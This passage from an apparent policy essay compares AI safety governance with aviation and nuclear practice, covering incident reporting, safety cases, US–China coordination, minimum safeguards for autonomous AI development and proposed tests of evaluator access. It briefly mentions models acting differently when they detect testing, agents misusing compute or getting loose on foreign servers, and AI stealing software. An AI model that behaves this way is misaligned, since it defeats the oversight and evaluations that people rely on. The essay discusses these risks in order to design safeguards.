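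AI labs can also learn from the Chernobyl disaster to add outside protection when they turn off safeguards for a test. The disaster happened in 1986 during a test for which staff had disabled some of the plant's safety systems. OpenAI's hacking tests similarly ran without its usual safeguards.

Aviation is best at learning from small failures. Since 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish anyone, has collected confidential reports of mistakes from American pilots, controllers and mechanics. The regulator usually waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the person reports it within ten days. The AI industry has no equivalent, and employees who see a near miss have little reason to write it up for other companies.

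Safety cases and delegated checks have also failed in both industries. A British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board, although it had a safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave concluded in his official 2009 review that the people who wrote the safety case had assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because the type had flown for decades. Boeing's own employees did much of the certification work on the 737 MAX for the American regulator, and two of the planes later crashed, killing 346 people. Companies that write their own safety cases and hire their own auditors risk both kinds of failure.

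Engineers understand the physics of a reactor, and an aircraft design stays in service for decades, which gives inspectors time to learn its faults. A new frontier model may arrive every six weeks with abilities nobody predicted. OpenAI cites this "emergent complexity" as the reason its safety cases can't yet match those of aviation or nuclear power. Unlike an aircraft, a model may also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) still argues that AI developers should learn from how older industries built their safety cases. That history is more useful for deciding who should write, challenge and approve a safety case than for deciding what evidence would prove a model safe.

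### Rules beyond one country

Even a perfect American law would bind only companies within its reach. Lifland's group therefore wants an international slowdown, since it thinks the US lead over China is too short. Amodei wants the US to seek safety coordination with China while keeping its export controls. He would block sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, cut off remote use of data centres from there, and act against distillation, the training of a model on a stronger model's answers.

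These two aims partly conflict. Controls that hold China back give American labs more time to be careful, but they also give China a reason to see safety talks as another way to keep it behind. IFP also recommends both, and argues that a longer lead gives the US more leverage in negotiations.

The US and China have agreed on little so far. In September, during China's state visit, the White House took steps to establish a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. A hotline helps after something has gone wrong, such as an agent loose on foreign servers, but it commits neither country to slow down or to let the other inspect anything. IFP wants the existing US–China dialogue on AI to draft joint guidelines on rapid capability growth and prepare ways of checking compliance. IFP also proposes a consortium to build a fully verifiable data centre, where outsiders could confirm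 what the chips were doing without seeing a company's secrets. OpenAI has called for international standards that cover both open and closed models, according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*.

Researchers from the two countries have got further toward agreement than their governments. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) sets out four safeguards that its contributors agreed on after a two-day workshop with 20 participants. The contributors include staff of the Shanghai AI Lab, Fudan University, Tsinghua University and Western safety groups. The paper says developers should understand how their models are trained and tested even when AI does the work, detect agents that misuse computing power, tell their home government quickly about catastrophic risks, and secure their software against theft by people or AI.

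Clymer and colleagues tie the first two safeguards to a threshold that a lab can check. A lab reaches it when losing its AI agents would hurt its software research more than laying off half its engineers and researchers. OpenAI may be close, since the median researcher in its staff survey would have given up 40% of the team's headcount to keep the agents. Clymer and colleagues warned that most of the safety practices they had in mind take more than two years to prepare.

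Under their third safeguard, each government would learn about dangers from its own companies, so neither country would have to open its labs to the other. That makes the safeguard easier to agree on than a shared cap, but also much weaker. The hotline would help only if governments used it to pass on what they learned.

### Testing the rules on the events of 2026

Labs and regulators could compare the three triggers without waiting for a new law. An outside team could take one lab's records from May to December 2026 and apply each trigger to every training run and test, using only what the lab knew at the time. The team would count how many dangerous and how many harmless runs each trigger would have stopped, and estimate how much research the lab would have lost. Reviewers would have to read the safety cases without knowing which runs had gone wrong, or hindsight would make their judgment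 look better than it was. If they approved most of the runs that later went wrong, officials would have a strong reason to prefer caps.

A similar test would show how much access evaluators need. Two teams would search the same lab for problems its staff had already found but not published, one under Apollo's terms and the other under METR's terms at Anthropic. If the team with fewer conversations and no internal messages missed most of the problems, OpenAI would have to give evaluators more access or accept that its assessments prove little.
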